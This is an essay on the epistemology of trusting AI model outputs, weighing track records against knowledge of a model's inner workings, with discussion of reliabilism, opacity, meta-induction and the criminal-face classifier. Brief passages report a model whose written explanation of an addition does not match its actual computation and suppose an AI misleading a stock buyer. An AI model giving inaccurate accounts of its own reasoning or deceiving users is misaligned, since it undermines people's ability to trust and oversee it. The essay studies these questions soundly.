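# When it is rational to believe a model's output: its track record and its inner workings

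## The question and the two kinds of reason

An artificial intelligence model takes an input, such as a question, a photograph or the description of a molecule, and returns an output. In machine learning, the model acquires its behaviour from data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote, so often nobody can say how it arrived at a particular output. Philosophers ask what would make it rational to believe such an output, and how strongly. A person might believe it because the model's earlier answers were mostly right, or because she knows something about how the model produces its answers. "Rational" here has the meaning it has in epistemology, the theory of knowledge, where a belief is justified when it is rational to hold, whether or not it turns out to be true.

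A simple example helps distinguish the two answers. Suppose a predictor has answered 1,000 questions without giving explanations, and 990 of its answers matched the true answers, which people established independently. Now it gives an answer that nobody can check. How firmly should someone who knows only the predictor's score believe the new answer? The example doesn't specify who chose the 1,000 questions, whether the 10 errors had anything in common, or how closely the new question resembles the old ones.

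The pure form of the case predates modern machine learning. In *The Theory of Everything* (1996), the opening chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, the physicist David Deutsch imagines that an extraterrestrial scientist leaves us an "oracle", a device that predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but explains nothing. Given the design of a spaceship and the details of a test flight, the oracle predicts how the ship will perform, but it cannot design the ship. If it predicts an explosion on take-off, it cannot tell the engineers how to prevent one. Deutsch concludes that the oracle would replace experiments but not theories. He adds that we already have one such oracle, the physical world, which gives us the result of any experiment we do, without an explanation.

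Deutsch was arguing against instrumentalism, the view that a scientific theory is only an instrument for making predictions, so he focuses on what the oracle would be good for. He hardly discusses whether to believe it, because his story stipulates that it is always right. Without that stipulation, its users would have to decide whether to believe it. They would have only the visitor's word for its accuracy until they tried it on experiments whose results they knew, and then they would have its score. Users of the predictor with 990 right answers are in the same position, except that their device has made a few mistakes.

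### Track-record reasons and mechanism reasons

A model's track record is the set of its past answers, scored against truths that people established independently of the model. A track-record reason to believe a new answer is based on how often the model has been right. A mechanism reason is based on knowledge of how the model produces the answer. Many writers call the first kind extrinsic and the second intrinsic, labels that come from work on trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) says that a person trusts a model when she perceives it as able to keep to some "contract", meaning a stated behaviour such as being correct, and accepts being vulnerable to what the model does.

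Extrinsic trust, on their account, comes from the model's behaviour under evaluation. They compare it to patients' trust in a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses, or who graduated from an institute known for examining its students rigorously. Such trust is justified only if the model can actually keep the contract and the evaluation is good, which means above all that the test cases match the cases on which people will later use the model. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's decision process. It requires that the user understand the true process, and that the process fit her prior idea of a good one for the task. Someone who discovers that a text classifier counts commas, and who thinks commas are irrelevant, has a reason to distrust it.

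Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the second condition on intrinsic trust with a small decision tree, in effect a short chain of yes-or-no tests, applied to a task that needs expert knowledge. A layperson can follow every branch and still gain no intrinsic trust, because she doesn't know which tests an expert would approve. So a mechanism reason always combines a fact about the model with a view about the subject.

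A mechanism can nevertheless bear on a single answer in a way that an overall score does not. Suppose a credit-scoring model is right half the time, no better than a coin. An explanation then reveals that it does better on some groups of applicants than on others. Its accuracy has not changed, but a loan officer can now tell which of its verdicts deserve more belief. Jacovi and colleagues use a case of this kind to argue that trust in a model's correctness is really a matter of having the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. (An analyst could also find this particular pattern by sorting the scored answers by group, without opening the model at all. The advantage of mechanism here is smaller than it looks.)

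The same paper uses a causal test to separate warranted from unwarranted trust. Trust is warranted if changing the model's real ability to keep the contract would change the trust. Suppose a user believes a model because its interface looks polished. Polish and accuracy may go together, since a large budget buys both, but if someone secretly made the model's predictions worse and left the interface alone, her trust would not change. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent and never breaks the contract. The paper also sketches an experiment based on this test, in which researchers measure users' trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again.

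Warranted trust in this sense differs slightly from justified belief. Suppose a forger gives someone a fake log showing that a model answered 990 of 1,000 questions correctly, and she has no reason to suspect fraud. Her trust does not depend on what the model can do, so it fails the causal test, but many philosophers would call her belief rational on the evidence she has. Trust also requires a perceived risk, whereas a person can believe an output when she has nothing to lose.

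Some grounds for belief do not fit neatly into either kind. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply the oracle to machine learning. They argue that anyone who views a model as a box with inputs and outputs gets "explanationless predictions" from it, and can believe them only for extrinsic reasons. Their examples of extrinsic reasons are that the model has generally been correct before and that we know something about its training. Knowledge of training is evidence about the model's score and about what the finished model computes, but it is not direct knowledge of either. Accounts of when to defer to a model tend to list facts about training alongside track record. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), for instance, includes both opaque training data and a poor track record among the grounds on which a user may reasonably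 withhold belief.

### Opacity

People often lack a mechanism reason because the process is opaque to them. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys (2009) gives the standard definition of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her ever to know them all.

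On this definition, a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. The same program can be opaque to its user but not to its author, or opaque to someone this year but not next. The definition is also strict, because not knowing one relevant element is enough to make the process opaque. Humphreys mentions that one could define partial opacity, but leaves that to the reader. Whether a process is opaque also depends heavily on which elements count as relevant, and this can vary between people. Humphreys observes that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another considers too trivial to mention.

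Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and too complex for any human to examine and justify each one. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, quotes an earlier passage in which Humphreys says that a computation slowed down enough for a person to inspect every step would in principle become transparent. This seems doubtful for neural networks, the large webs of simple numerical units behind most current models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers already have complete access to a network's numbers and can repeat its operations exactly. A full trace of the computation even amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output. But the trace is seldom concise or illuminating, and a person who read through it slowly would still not know which operations mattered or what they were for.

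"Black box" is the looser, more popular term. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes a black box as a model whose inputs and outputs we can see without seeing why one leads to the other. It also reports that the phrase can refer to a deliberate method, in which scientists ignore a model's details because they judge them irrelevant to their purpose. A person may therefore choose to rely only on a model's track record as a reason to believe its output.

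### Three senses of "internal content"

Requests to look inside a model, or to believe it for what it contains and not for its record, can refer to three different things:

- the computation that takes place in the network;
- the reasoning that the model writes out, which for language models goes by the name "chain of thought" when it comes before the answer;
- the argument for the answer, that is, the considerations about the subject itself that support the claim.

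A sum in simple arithmetic pulls them apart. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at the company that develops the language model Claude traced what happens in the network when it adds 36 and 59. They found two paths working in parallel. One computes a rough approximation of the total, the other fixes the last digit exactly, and together they produce 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote out the method that children learn at school, in which one adds 6 and 9, writes down the 5 and carries the 1. (By Anthropic's own account the tracing method captures only a fraction of the total computation, so the picture of the two paths may be incomplete.)

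The written answer is wrong as a report on the computation, but it is a perfectly good argument that 36 and 59 make 95, and anyone with a pencil can confirm it without knowing anything about networks. A reader who takes it as a report needs some evidence that the text matches the computation, but if she takes it as an argument, she only needs to be able to follow it, regardless of what happened inside the model.

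Published discussions do not always distinguish a model's computation from the argument for its output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe an AI that tells a user to buy a certain stock. They say the user may want reasons based on the business fundamentals, not just evidence that earlier tips did well, especially since the AI might be trying to mislead him. But business fundamentals are facts about a company, and a model could print a sound analysis of them that played no part in its choice of the stock. The user could check the analysis to find out whether the stock is a good purchase, but he would need to know about the computation to find out whether the AI is trying to mislead him. Jacovi and colleagues' example of intrinsic trust raises the same difficulty. Their doctor cites respectable studies for her claims, and these support the diagnosis whatever led her to it.

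A "mechanism reason" is based only on knowledge of the model's computation. A model's written reasoning can supply one if there are grounds to think it reports the computation correctly. When a person checks an argument for herself, she gains a reason for belief that does not depend on the model's track record or on knowledge of its computation.

A faithful explanation correctly reports what the model computes, but it doesn't show whether the model's outputs are correct. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, note that one assesses faithfulness by comparing an explanation with the model, and reliability by comparing the model's outputs with what actually happens. This also explains why the layperson with the decision tree is stuck.

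### Internal to the model, internal to the believer

The word "internal" is also confusing, because epistemologists used it in another sense before anyone applied it to algorithms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, it usually refers either to what a thinker can access by reflection or to what belongs to her mental life. Internalists hold that two people who are alike in these respects have justification for the same beliefs. Externalists deny this because they think facts beyond the thinker's perspective can also matter, such as whether the process that formed her belief is reliable.

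The philosopher Laurence BonJour gave a well-known example against simple forms of externalism. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects, but he has no evidence for or against the existence of such a power or his possession of it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour thinks this belief is unjustified. Some externalists disagree, and others reply that justification requires both a reliable process and something on the thinker's side.

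In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) distinguishes "internalist and externalist" epistemologies of algorithms by whether justification comes from inside or outside the algorithm. Justification by transparency is "internal to the algorithm" because it depends on surveying the workings that produced the output. His own position is a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it was produced by a process that mostly yields truths. He calls it external because it relies on indicators such as test metrics and expert competence.

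The distinction between what is internal and external to a predictor only appears to match the distinction between what is internal and external to a person's perspective. A person who has read that the predictor got 990 questions out of 1,000 right knows something external to the predictor, but this knowledge is part of her own perspective. She can cite it when someone asks why she believes the next answer, and an internalist has no reason to dismiss it. Norman has no such evidence because he has never checked his visions against the facts. If he had a record of a thousand checked visions, his case would be different. Conversely, a network may contain a mechanism that makes it reliable but that no researcher has found. That mechanism is internal to the algorithm but outside everyone's perspective. BonJour's objection therefore applies to relying on a reliability that one knows nothing about,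 not to relying on a known track record.

### Four ways a claim can be unverifiable

Nobody can check the predictor's new assertion. A claim is unverifiable for a person if she cannot check it directly when she has to decide whether to believe it. This can happen for different reasons.

Sometimes the check is too dangerous to run. In Deutsch's spaceship example, the engineers could build the prototype and launch it, but they would be risking the lives of test pilots, and they consult the oracle to avoid that risk.

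Sometimes an output can be checked only after someone has to decide whether to act on it. If a model forecasts strong wind for tomorrow, a householder has to decide today whether to tie things down. By tomorrow night, the forecast will be part of the model's track record as a hit or a miss.

A person may also be unable to check a claim because they lack the competence. BenevolentAI, a system that searches and combines biomedical data, helped researchers identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Durán reports that part of the case for the drug is that it inhibits AAK1, which is associated with the virus's passage into cells. A biochemist can investigate that claim, but a patient has to rely on what the biochemist says. Jacovi and colleagues class such expert opinion as an extrinsic source of trust for the layperson, even when the expert has judged the model's reasoning.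 The expert's mechanism reason then reaches the layperson as testimony. A model's claims may also exceed what any human specialist can assess.

Finally, there are claims that no observation would ever settle. Deutsch quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that it "simply doesn't matter" whether we ascribe the images on astronomers' photographic plates to gravitational fields acting on planets and photons or to a curvature of space and time. If both descriptions predict the same images, we can't use the images to decide between them. Someone who agrees with Weinberg that this makes the choice unimportant may doubt that there is anything here to believe. Deutsch thinks it matters a great deal which description is true.

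The first three obstacles may lift, since they depend on a person's budget, the date and the person's training, but the fourth does not depend on these. Deutsch's oracle would never face the fourth, because it only predicts the outcomes of experiments, and running the experiment would show whether its prediction was right. A language model can be asked whether it will rain, but also whether gravity is a force or a curvature. Its answer to the second question could never have been among the thousand that people scored, because they can only score an answer against a truth that somebody has established.

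## The view that a good track record is enough

On the view that a good track record is enough, someone can rationally believe the answers of the predictor that got 990 out of 1,000 right, even if she never learns how it works. Some people hold this view because they accept a general theory of justification on which the workings of a process matter only insofar as they affect its accuracy. Others hold it because they have looked at what happens when people prefer understanding to scores, and think people should go by the scores.

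### Goldman's process reliabilism

The general theory is reliabilism, which took its classic form in Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, a number of epistemologists later saw this paper as a turning point, which one of them, Michael Williams, called "the Reliabilist Revolution".

Goldman wants to explain what makes a belief justified without using terms like "justified" or "has good grounds". He first tests older principles, including one that says a belief is justified if holding it guarantees that it is true. His character Nelson believes a very complex mathematical truth. Mathematical truths could not have been false, so Nelson cannot be wrong, but he reached his belief through utterly confused reasoning. Another character, Humperdink, has learned from a bogus logician that any statement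 joining at least 40 alternatives with "or" is very probably true. He applies this rule to a statement whose seventh alternative is "I exist". The statement is true whenever Humperdink believes it, but he hasn't noticed why, and he believes it only because of the worthless rule.

Goldman argues that the old principles fail because they ignore what causes a belief. He proposes that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly yields truths, as perception and memory do and wishful thinking does not. Reasoning starts from other beliefs, so Goldman asks whether those beliefs were justified and whether the reasoning would mostly lead from true beliefs to true conclusions.

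The believer doesn't have to know any of this. Goldman doesn't assume that a person with a justified belief can state her justification, or even that she has an argument or a reason. A child who sees a dog and believes it is in front of her has a justified belief, although she knows nothing about retinas. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, credits the theory with two larger advantages. It sheds light on how justification is connected with truth, and it could provide a way to fit justification into a naturalistic picture of the world.

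Goldman was thinking of a person's own cognitive processes, so applying his theory to a model means extending it. The extension seems natural enough, because when a person believes the predictor's answer, the process that forms her belief includes the machine and is right about as often as the machine is. But one could describe that process as "believing this predictor", "believing this predictor about chemistry" or "believing computers", and these have different success rates. Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, counts this "generality problem" among the three most important difficulties for Goldman. It is closely related to the problem of choosing a reference class, the set of past cases whose success rate one applies to the present case.

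### Durán's computational reliabilism

Durán makes the extension to algorithms explicit, and defines his view against its rival, transparency. If transparency is what justifies belief, a person is justified in believing an output just in case two conditions hold: someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached the output, and she has reasons to believe that this was the path. On his own view, computational reliabilism, she is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, and to get there its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of various "reliability indicators". (He uses "true" loosely, to mean adequate for the purposes at hand.)

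The transparency definition also includes a condition on the person's own reasons. The reliabilist definition has no such condition, so, read literally, it allows someone who has never heard of a reliability indicator to be justified, as long as the algorithm is reliable and its makers did their work properly.

Durán sorts the indicators into three types:

- *Technical performance.* If a model predicts how a patient's disease will progress, its makers can compare the prediction with clinical data from earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. Failures count as well. Durán mentions Therac-25, a radiation machine whose poorly tested software led to overdoses.
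- *Computer-based scientific practice.* This covers how far the algorithm incorporates the concepts, theories and expertise of its field. BenevolentAI, the system behind the baricitinib proposal, contains a graph of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs.
- *Social construction of reliability.* Scientists debate, test and try to replicate the outputs. After the baricitinib proposal, Favalli and colleagues warned that the drug could weaken patients' antiviral defences, and that this was most dangerous for immunodeficient patients. Richardson, who had led the team using BenevolentAI, largely accepted the warning, and research on the drug continued.

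None of these indicators is decisive alone, and Durán expects their weight to vary with the context. He also thinks that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, did well in the United States on his account, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local clinicians' best diagnoses. (This measures agreement with local doctors, who may themselves be wrong.)

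For Durán, reliability is a propensity to produce true outputs in most cases, which is more than a past score. A thing can have a propensity without ever having shown it, as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. He follows the philosopher William Alston, for whom a reliable instrument is one that *would* usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases if those cases came up. In an earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán called his view frequentist instead, and he still says that the choice between frequency and propensity makes no difference to his purposes.

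The difference between a predictor's record and its propensity to be right matters to someone deciding whether to believe it. If a million people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, about 977 of them should get all ten right, but each of those people should still be expected to get only half of future tosses right. A new model may have an excellent propensity to be right and no record at all. The predictor's 990 right answers are therefore only evidence that it is reliable, and the believer, or someone she relies on, has to infer its propensity from the score.

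### Simple rules that match or beat experts

A more practical case for track records comes from psychology. Bishop and Trout (2002), in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, review research on statistical prediction rules, which are mechanical formulas that turn a few measured cues into a prediction. One such rule predicts the auction price of mature red Bordeaux. It multiplies each cue, such as the age of the vintage or the weather in the region, by a weight chosen to fit past prices, then adds the results. The rule accounts for 83% of the variance in price.

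In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reported on 20 studies in which experts and formulas made predictions from the same evidence. He found the formulas more reliable, and Bishop and Trout say that almost every unambiguous comparison since then has supported him. They call the result the Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling: given the same evidence, the formulas are at least as reliable as human experts, and typically more reliable. Meehl wrote in 1986 that hardly half a dozen studies favoured the clinician even weakly, and Bishop and Trout put the total at 140 studies by 1991.

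Some of these rules are very crude. Bishop and Trout (2005), in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, describe one that predicted whether electroshock therapy would succeed, using only the patient's marital status, how long the psychotic distress had lasted and a rating of the patient's insight into their condition. It did better than the hospital's medical and psychological staff. Another rule separated neurotic from psychotic patients using a personality questionnaire. It did better than clinical psychologists, even when they saw its result before making their own judgments. For many predictions about people, the formula's weights hardly matter, provided that the cues are right and each counts in the right direction. Equal weights do about as well as carefully fitted ones.

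Bishop and Trout use these results to argue against internalism, the view that justification depends on what the believer can grasp. Someone who knows the research may have to make a prediction of this kind without being able to build the best formula. She can give the cues equal weights and add them up, or weigh the evidence by her own judgment. Bishop and Trout argue that an internalism meant to guide action will often tell her to use her judgment, even though she knows that this is harder and less accurate, and they call such advice "epistemic masochism".

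People who resist the formulas often accept that the formulas are more accurate than experts in the long run, but deny that this settles the case in front of them. Bishop and Trout trace this objection to a puzzle from the philosopher Charles Peirce. If 99 of 100 cards are red, the next card is still either red or not, and the other 99 can't change that. Bishop and Trout answer mainly with evidence that people are overconfident, which explains the resistance but doesn't solve the puzzle. A better answer is that the reason to believe an expert about this case is also her track record on similar cases, which is worse than the formula's.

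People should override the formula when they know a decisive fact that it doesn't take into account. For example, if a rule accurately predicts how often a man goes to the cinema each week, anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the rule. In practice, experts who are allowed to override a formula find such exceptions far too often, and they end up less accurate than if they had followed it every time.

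The broken leg also shows how these rules differ from an oracle. Anyone can read the cinema formula and see that it has no term for injuries, so she knows that it will fail this week. With the predictor, she wouldn't know what information it had used. The research shows that an expert's feeling of understanding is a poor guide to accuracy, but it doesn't show that knowledge of the predictor itself is useless. A formula can also be more accurate than the experts and still often be wrong, since Bishop and Trout themselves say that even the best rules for predicting human behaviour are not especially reliable. In addition, all of these comparisons involved outcomes that eventually became known. Bishop and Trout regard outcome information as the chief test of a method, perhaps the only one, and there is no such information for an answer that nobody can check.

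### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that people who demand explanations from medical AI are asking for something that medicine itself often lacks. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although nobody is certain why it helps. Their confidence in these drugs rests on what happened to the patients who took them. London also warns against relying on medicine's theories about why a treatment should work, because they are often uncertain or mistaken. He would rather have careful tests of a system's accuracy on the task doctors will use it for.

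This is a good argument against the claim that nobody may rely on anything she can't explain. It is a weaker argument for believing a particular output. A trial of aspirin tests the same claim, that aspirin relieves pain, in many patients, whereas each of a model's successes involves a different claim. A closer parallel would be a trial of the practice of following the model, in which doctors treat some patients on its advice and others without it. If the first group did better, a hospital would have good reason to use the model, but it might still not know which individual diagnoses were true.

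### Why past success should count at all

All these arguments assume that what has worked will go on working. David Hume's problem of induction is that nobody seems able to justify this assumption without circularity. In *The Impact of Meta-Induction*, Schurz (2021) illustrates this circularity with an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. Someone might argue that induction has succeeded in the past, so, by induction, it will succeed in future. But a person who always expects the opposite of what has happened so far can reason in the same way. Her method has failed in the past, so, by her method, it will succeed in future. Both arguments have true premises and the same structure, but their conclusions contradict each other.

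Schurz argues that one way of using track records does nearly as well as the best predictor available, whatever the world is like. He calls it meta-induction because it applies induction to methods of prediction instead of to events, and he had already presented it in *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game*. His claim is weaker than a proof that induction will succeed. He doesn't attempt such a proof because no method would succeed in a world where nothing is predictable, and nobody can rule out in advance that we live in one.

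The setting is a game with repeated rounds. In each round, m predictors state a number between 0 and 1 for an event that will either happen (1) or not happen (0). The meta-inductivist sees their numbers and announces a weighted average of them. Then the event happens or fails to happen, and everybody scores 1 minus the distance between their number and the result. After n rounds, a predictor with a total score of S gets a weight proportional to

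exp(η × S), where η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1)).

The weight therefore grows exponentially with the total score, at a rate η that falls as the game goes on. If "success rate" means average score per round, then after n rounds

(success rate of the best predictor) − (success rate of the meta-inductivist) ≤ 1.77 × √(ln m / n).

Suppose two weather forecasters, Ann and Bob, each predict either 1 (rain) or 0 (no rain) every day. After 10 days, Ann has been right 9 times and Bob 6 times. With η at about 0.71, Ann's weight is exp(0.71 × 3) ≈ 8.4 times Bob's. If Ann now predicts rain and Bob predicts none, the meta-inductivist announces about 0.89. After 100 days at the same rates, Ann will have been right 90 times and Bob 60 times, and Bob's share of the weight will have fallen below one part in a thousand.

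The bound covers the worst case. With ten predictors and 1,000 rounds, it is 1.77 × √(2.303/1,000), or about 0.085. If the best of the ten has been right 99% of the time, the meta-inductivist's success rate is at least 90.5%. After 10,000 rounds she can be at most 2.7 percentage points behind, but after 100 rounds the guarantee is weak, since she could be as much as 27 points behind. Adding predictors raises the bound slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of their number. With a thousand predictors, the gap after 1,000 rounds would be at most 15 points.

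The theorem holds even if the predictors are dishonest or the world is irregular, because the meta-inductivist takes a weighted average of the predictions. If she instead copied whoever had the best record so far, a group of deceivers could drive her success rate down to zero by predicting well until she copied them and badly afterwards.

Schurz then counts ordinary induction as one of the competing methods. As far as anyone has observed, it has done better than clairvoyance and other rivals, so someone who follows track records should favour it. This argument isn't circular, because the case for following track records rests on the theorem. The argument gives the user of a predictor a reason to prefer the method that has scored 99% to those that have scored less.

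A person can have good reason to prefer a method without having good reason to believe its next answer. The theorem doesn't rule out that the best available method is wrong most of the time. *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction* (Pitts, 2023) describes this sort of argument as justifying an action, namely adopting a means of prediction. The argument gives a person a reason to follow a particular predictor when she has to predict something. To be 99% confident in the next answer, she must also assume that the predictor will do about as well as before.

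The theorem also depends on feedback. The weights are calculated from S, which can be updated only when someone learns whether the event happened. Suppose that after their hundredth day, Ann and Bob move on to questions that nobody can ever settle. The weights will then stay fixed, with more than 99.9% on Ann. If she is wrong about all these questions and Bob is right about all of them, the meta-inductivist will be almost completely wrong for as long as the game continues. The bound still holds for the 100 scored rounds, but it doesn't cover the later ones. Delayed feedback does less harm, because the weights can be updated once the result is known. Some versions of the method work for a player who learns only how her own choice turned out, with a slightly weaker guarantee, but they still require that feedback.

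Pitts adds that the record itself may be disputed. The Stoics used much the same reasoning to defend divination along with science, because they believed reports that diviners had been right. When two sides disagree about whose predictions came true, each may bring its own version of the past, and the theorem doesn't determine which reports to accept. Even an honest record may be too short: if a real clairvoyant makes a handful of predictions and then retires, meta-induction may never distinguish her from the lucky guessers. A user of the predictor similarly relies on whoever scored the 1,000 questions.

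### Norman, Truetemp and the known record

A well-known objection to Goldman's theory uses examples of people who are reliable but have no idea that they are. One is BonJour's clairvoyant Norman, and another is Mr Truetemp, whom the philosopher Keith Lehrer introduced in 1990. A surgeon has put a tiny device in Truetemp's head without telling him. It measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. He thinks that it is 104 degrees and accepts the thought without asking where it came from or checking a thermometer. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp doesn't know that it is 104 degrees, even though a highly reliable process produced his belief.

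Olsson's *Reliabilism* lists both cases among the standard objections to the theory. A person can easily be in Truetemp's position with respect to a model. She asks a chatbot a question and believes the answer, without ever having compared its answers with anything else. If the chatbot is in fact very accurate on such questions, Goldman's principle, extended to machines, implies that her belief is justified. But most people who think Truetemp should have looked at a thermometer will also think she should have checked a few of the chatbot's answers.

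A defender of track records can agree with them, because a known record supplies the reason that Norman and Truetemp lack. Pitts quotes Hans Reichenbach, who wrote in 1938 about how to treat a man who claims to be clairvoyant. We ask for his forecasts and compare them with what happens later. If they match well, we infer by induction that his future forecasts will be true too. This test doesn't require us to know how clairvoyance works or whether it makes sense.

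The reply works, but it turns the view into one about evidence. On Goldman's theory, reliability justifies the belief. In the reply, the believer's evidence of reliability justifies it, and she could have this evidence about a predictor that has merely been lucky. Schurz makes a related point against externalists, that we have access only to the past record and must infer reliability from it. Someone who says that a good track record is enough should therefore mean a record that the believer knows about, directly or through people she has reason to trust, together with grounds for extending it to the new case.

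### The classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán's own example is a warning against relying on accuracy alone. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". About 1,120 of their roughly 1,850 photographs showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. Wu and Zhang reported an AUC of 0.954 and announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

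Durán takes the figure to mean that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly, but the figure is an AUC, or "area under the curve". The AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen photograph from the "criminal" group a higher score for criminality than a randomly chosen photograph from the other group. It measures how well the network ranks the faces, and doesn't depend on the score at which a face counts as criminal. If Wu and Zhang had set that threshold so low that every face counted as criminal, the AUC would still have been 0.954, but the network would have classified only about 730 out of 1,850 faces, or 39%, correctly.

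Wu and Zhang checked for errors by retraining the network with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about the level of chance. This suggests that the original result reflected a real regularity in the photographs rather than an artefact of the training method. But random labels break every link between photographs and categories, including irrelevant ones. If the two sets of photographs differed in how they were taken or selected, the network could have learned that difference, and its accuracy would also have fallen to about chance once the labels were random.

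Durán says that Wu and Zhang aren't justified in believing that someone is a criminal on the basis of facial traits alone, however accurate the network is. He points out that developers can manufacture high accuracy through their choice of data and settings. Criminality also depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network has no information about either. In his view, transparency wouldn't help, because Wu and Zhang would only be justifying the output by citing the functions that produced it. He compares the network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted well but was wrong about how the planets move.

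I think the comparison with Ptolemy supports the other side. An astronomer who used Ptolemy's tables to work out where Mars would be that night was rational to believe the answer, though the tables couldn't justify his belief about the orbits. Similarly, no score on photographs could establish a law about the faces of law-abiding people, but it might support a belief about the next photograph. If the network had gone on to classify 95% of new faces correctly for decades, in many countries, with photographs that independent investigators had collected, it would be strange to give its next classification no weight.

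Someone who relies only on track records can point out that the network has no such record. If one person in a hundred in a town is a criminal, a version that flags 90% of criminals and 10% of everyone else would flag 90 criminals and 990 others among 10,000 people. Only one flag in twelve would be correct. About 39% of the people in Wu and Zhang's collection belonged to the "criminal" group, so we can learn little from it about how often a flag would be right in such a town. A careful reading of the score already gives us good reason not to believe the network about a stranger.

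Durán prefers to add indicators, but it isn't clear that all of them are track-record reasons. Validation against earlier patients certainly is one. The past success of a technique, such as the search method inside BenevolentAI, is one in a looser sense, although the successes belong to other programs and one has to know that this program uses the technique. In the debate over baricitinib, however, Favalli and colleagues were assessing the claim rather than the algorithm. They argued from what the drug does in the body, and their argument would have been just as strong if a chemist had proposed the drug.

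The most important indicator against the face classifier is the integration of scientific knowledge. Durán illustrates it with an imaginary twin of BenevolentAI that finds patterns in data but contains no accepted models or concepts from biology. If the twin recommended a drug, he says, researchers should believe the recommendation only once it fitted what they know about COVID-19 and clinical trials had shown the drug's worth. The real system deserves more belief because its makers built biological knowledge into it. Durán classes this as external to the algorithm, but nobody can know that a program uses a graph of genes and diseases without knowing something about how it produces its answers. In this report's terms, the use of such a graph is a mechanism reason, though a rough one. So computational reliabilism, with all its indicators, is not the view that a good track record is enough.

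## The view that one must know how the model works

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that 990 right answers out of 1,000 would not be enough to justify believing the predictor's next answer. They argue that a score only describes cases people have already checked, and that someone must also know how the predictor arrives at its answers, because only this could show whether the next case is of a kind it handles well.

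### Deutsch's hurricane and grass cure

Unlike David Deutsch's oracle, which never makes mistakes, real weather forecasts are incomplete and sometimes wrong. In *The Theory of Everything*, Deutsch observes that forecasters make up for this by explaining how they reached their predictions. If they forecast wind for tomorrow, he should take more precautions when the cause they give is a distant hurricane than when it is a nearby area of high pressure, even though the forecast is the same. The explanation helps him judge how reliable the forecast is and work out what it implies for where he lives.

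A forecaster could convey part of this without an explanation, for example by adding that there is a 5% chance of winds strong enough to take off a roof. People could score such numbers against the weather, so the numbers would become part of the forecaster's track record. But they wouldn't help someone in a valley that no forecast covers, whereas knowing about the hurricane might.

Deutsch also thinks we are right to reject most unexplained predictions without testing them. His example is the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. Anyone could test it, but nobody does, because it doesn't explain how the cure would work. Infinitely many theories like this are compatible with what we have observed so far, so we could never test them all.

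Nothing supports the grass cure, though, while the predictor's track record supports its answers. If the predictor predicted that grass cures colds, its users would have a reason to organise a trial that they wouldn't have if a stranger had made the claim. Deutsch's remark about infinitely many theories is more troubling when applied to the predictor itself. Infinitely many ways of answering questions would have produced the same 1,000 answers but differ on the next one. Most of them are contrived, such as a method that works for exactly 1,000 questions and then fails, but ordinary training of neural networks can produce rival methods that aren't contrived.

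### Equal scores, different networks

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, makes these rivals central to an argument about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. His argument has four steps:

1. Researchers measure a network's accuracy on test cases drawn at random from the same source as the training cases. They then assume that the cases they meet later will resemble these.
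2. This assumption often lacks a principled basis. In many fields, extreme events are far more common than a bell curve would suggest, and even a large test set will miss many of the ways in which a case can be unusual.
3. Training can yield many networks that do equally well on the test but behave very differently in use.
4. To discard the bad ones, researchers would need to know which patterns each network relies on, and opacity usually prevents this.

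Duede concludes that the score alone, which he calls a "brute inductive" consideration, can't justify scientists in believing that a network is reliable, though he doesn't conclude that it is unreliable.

Suppose a second predictor also got 990 of the 1,000 questions right, and the two disagree about the question that nobody can check. Their records are equally good, so the records give no reason to believe one over the other. Someone who has only one of the predictors is in much the same position if she knows that the same training could just as easily have produced the other.

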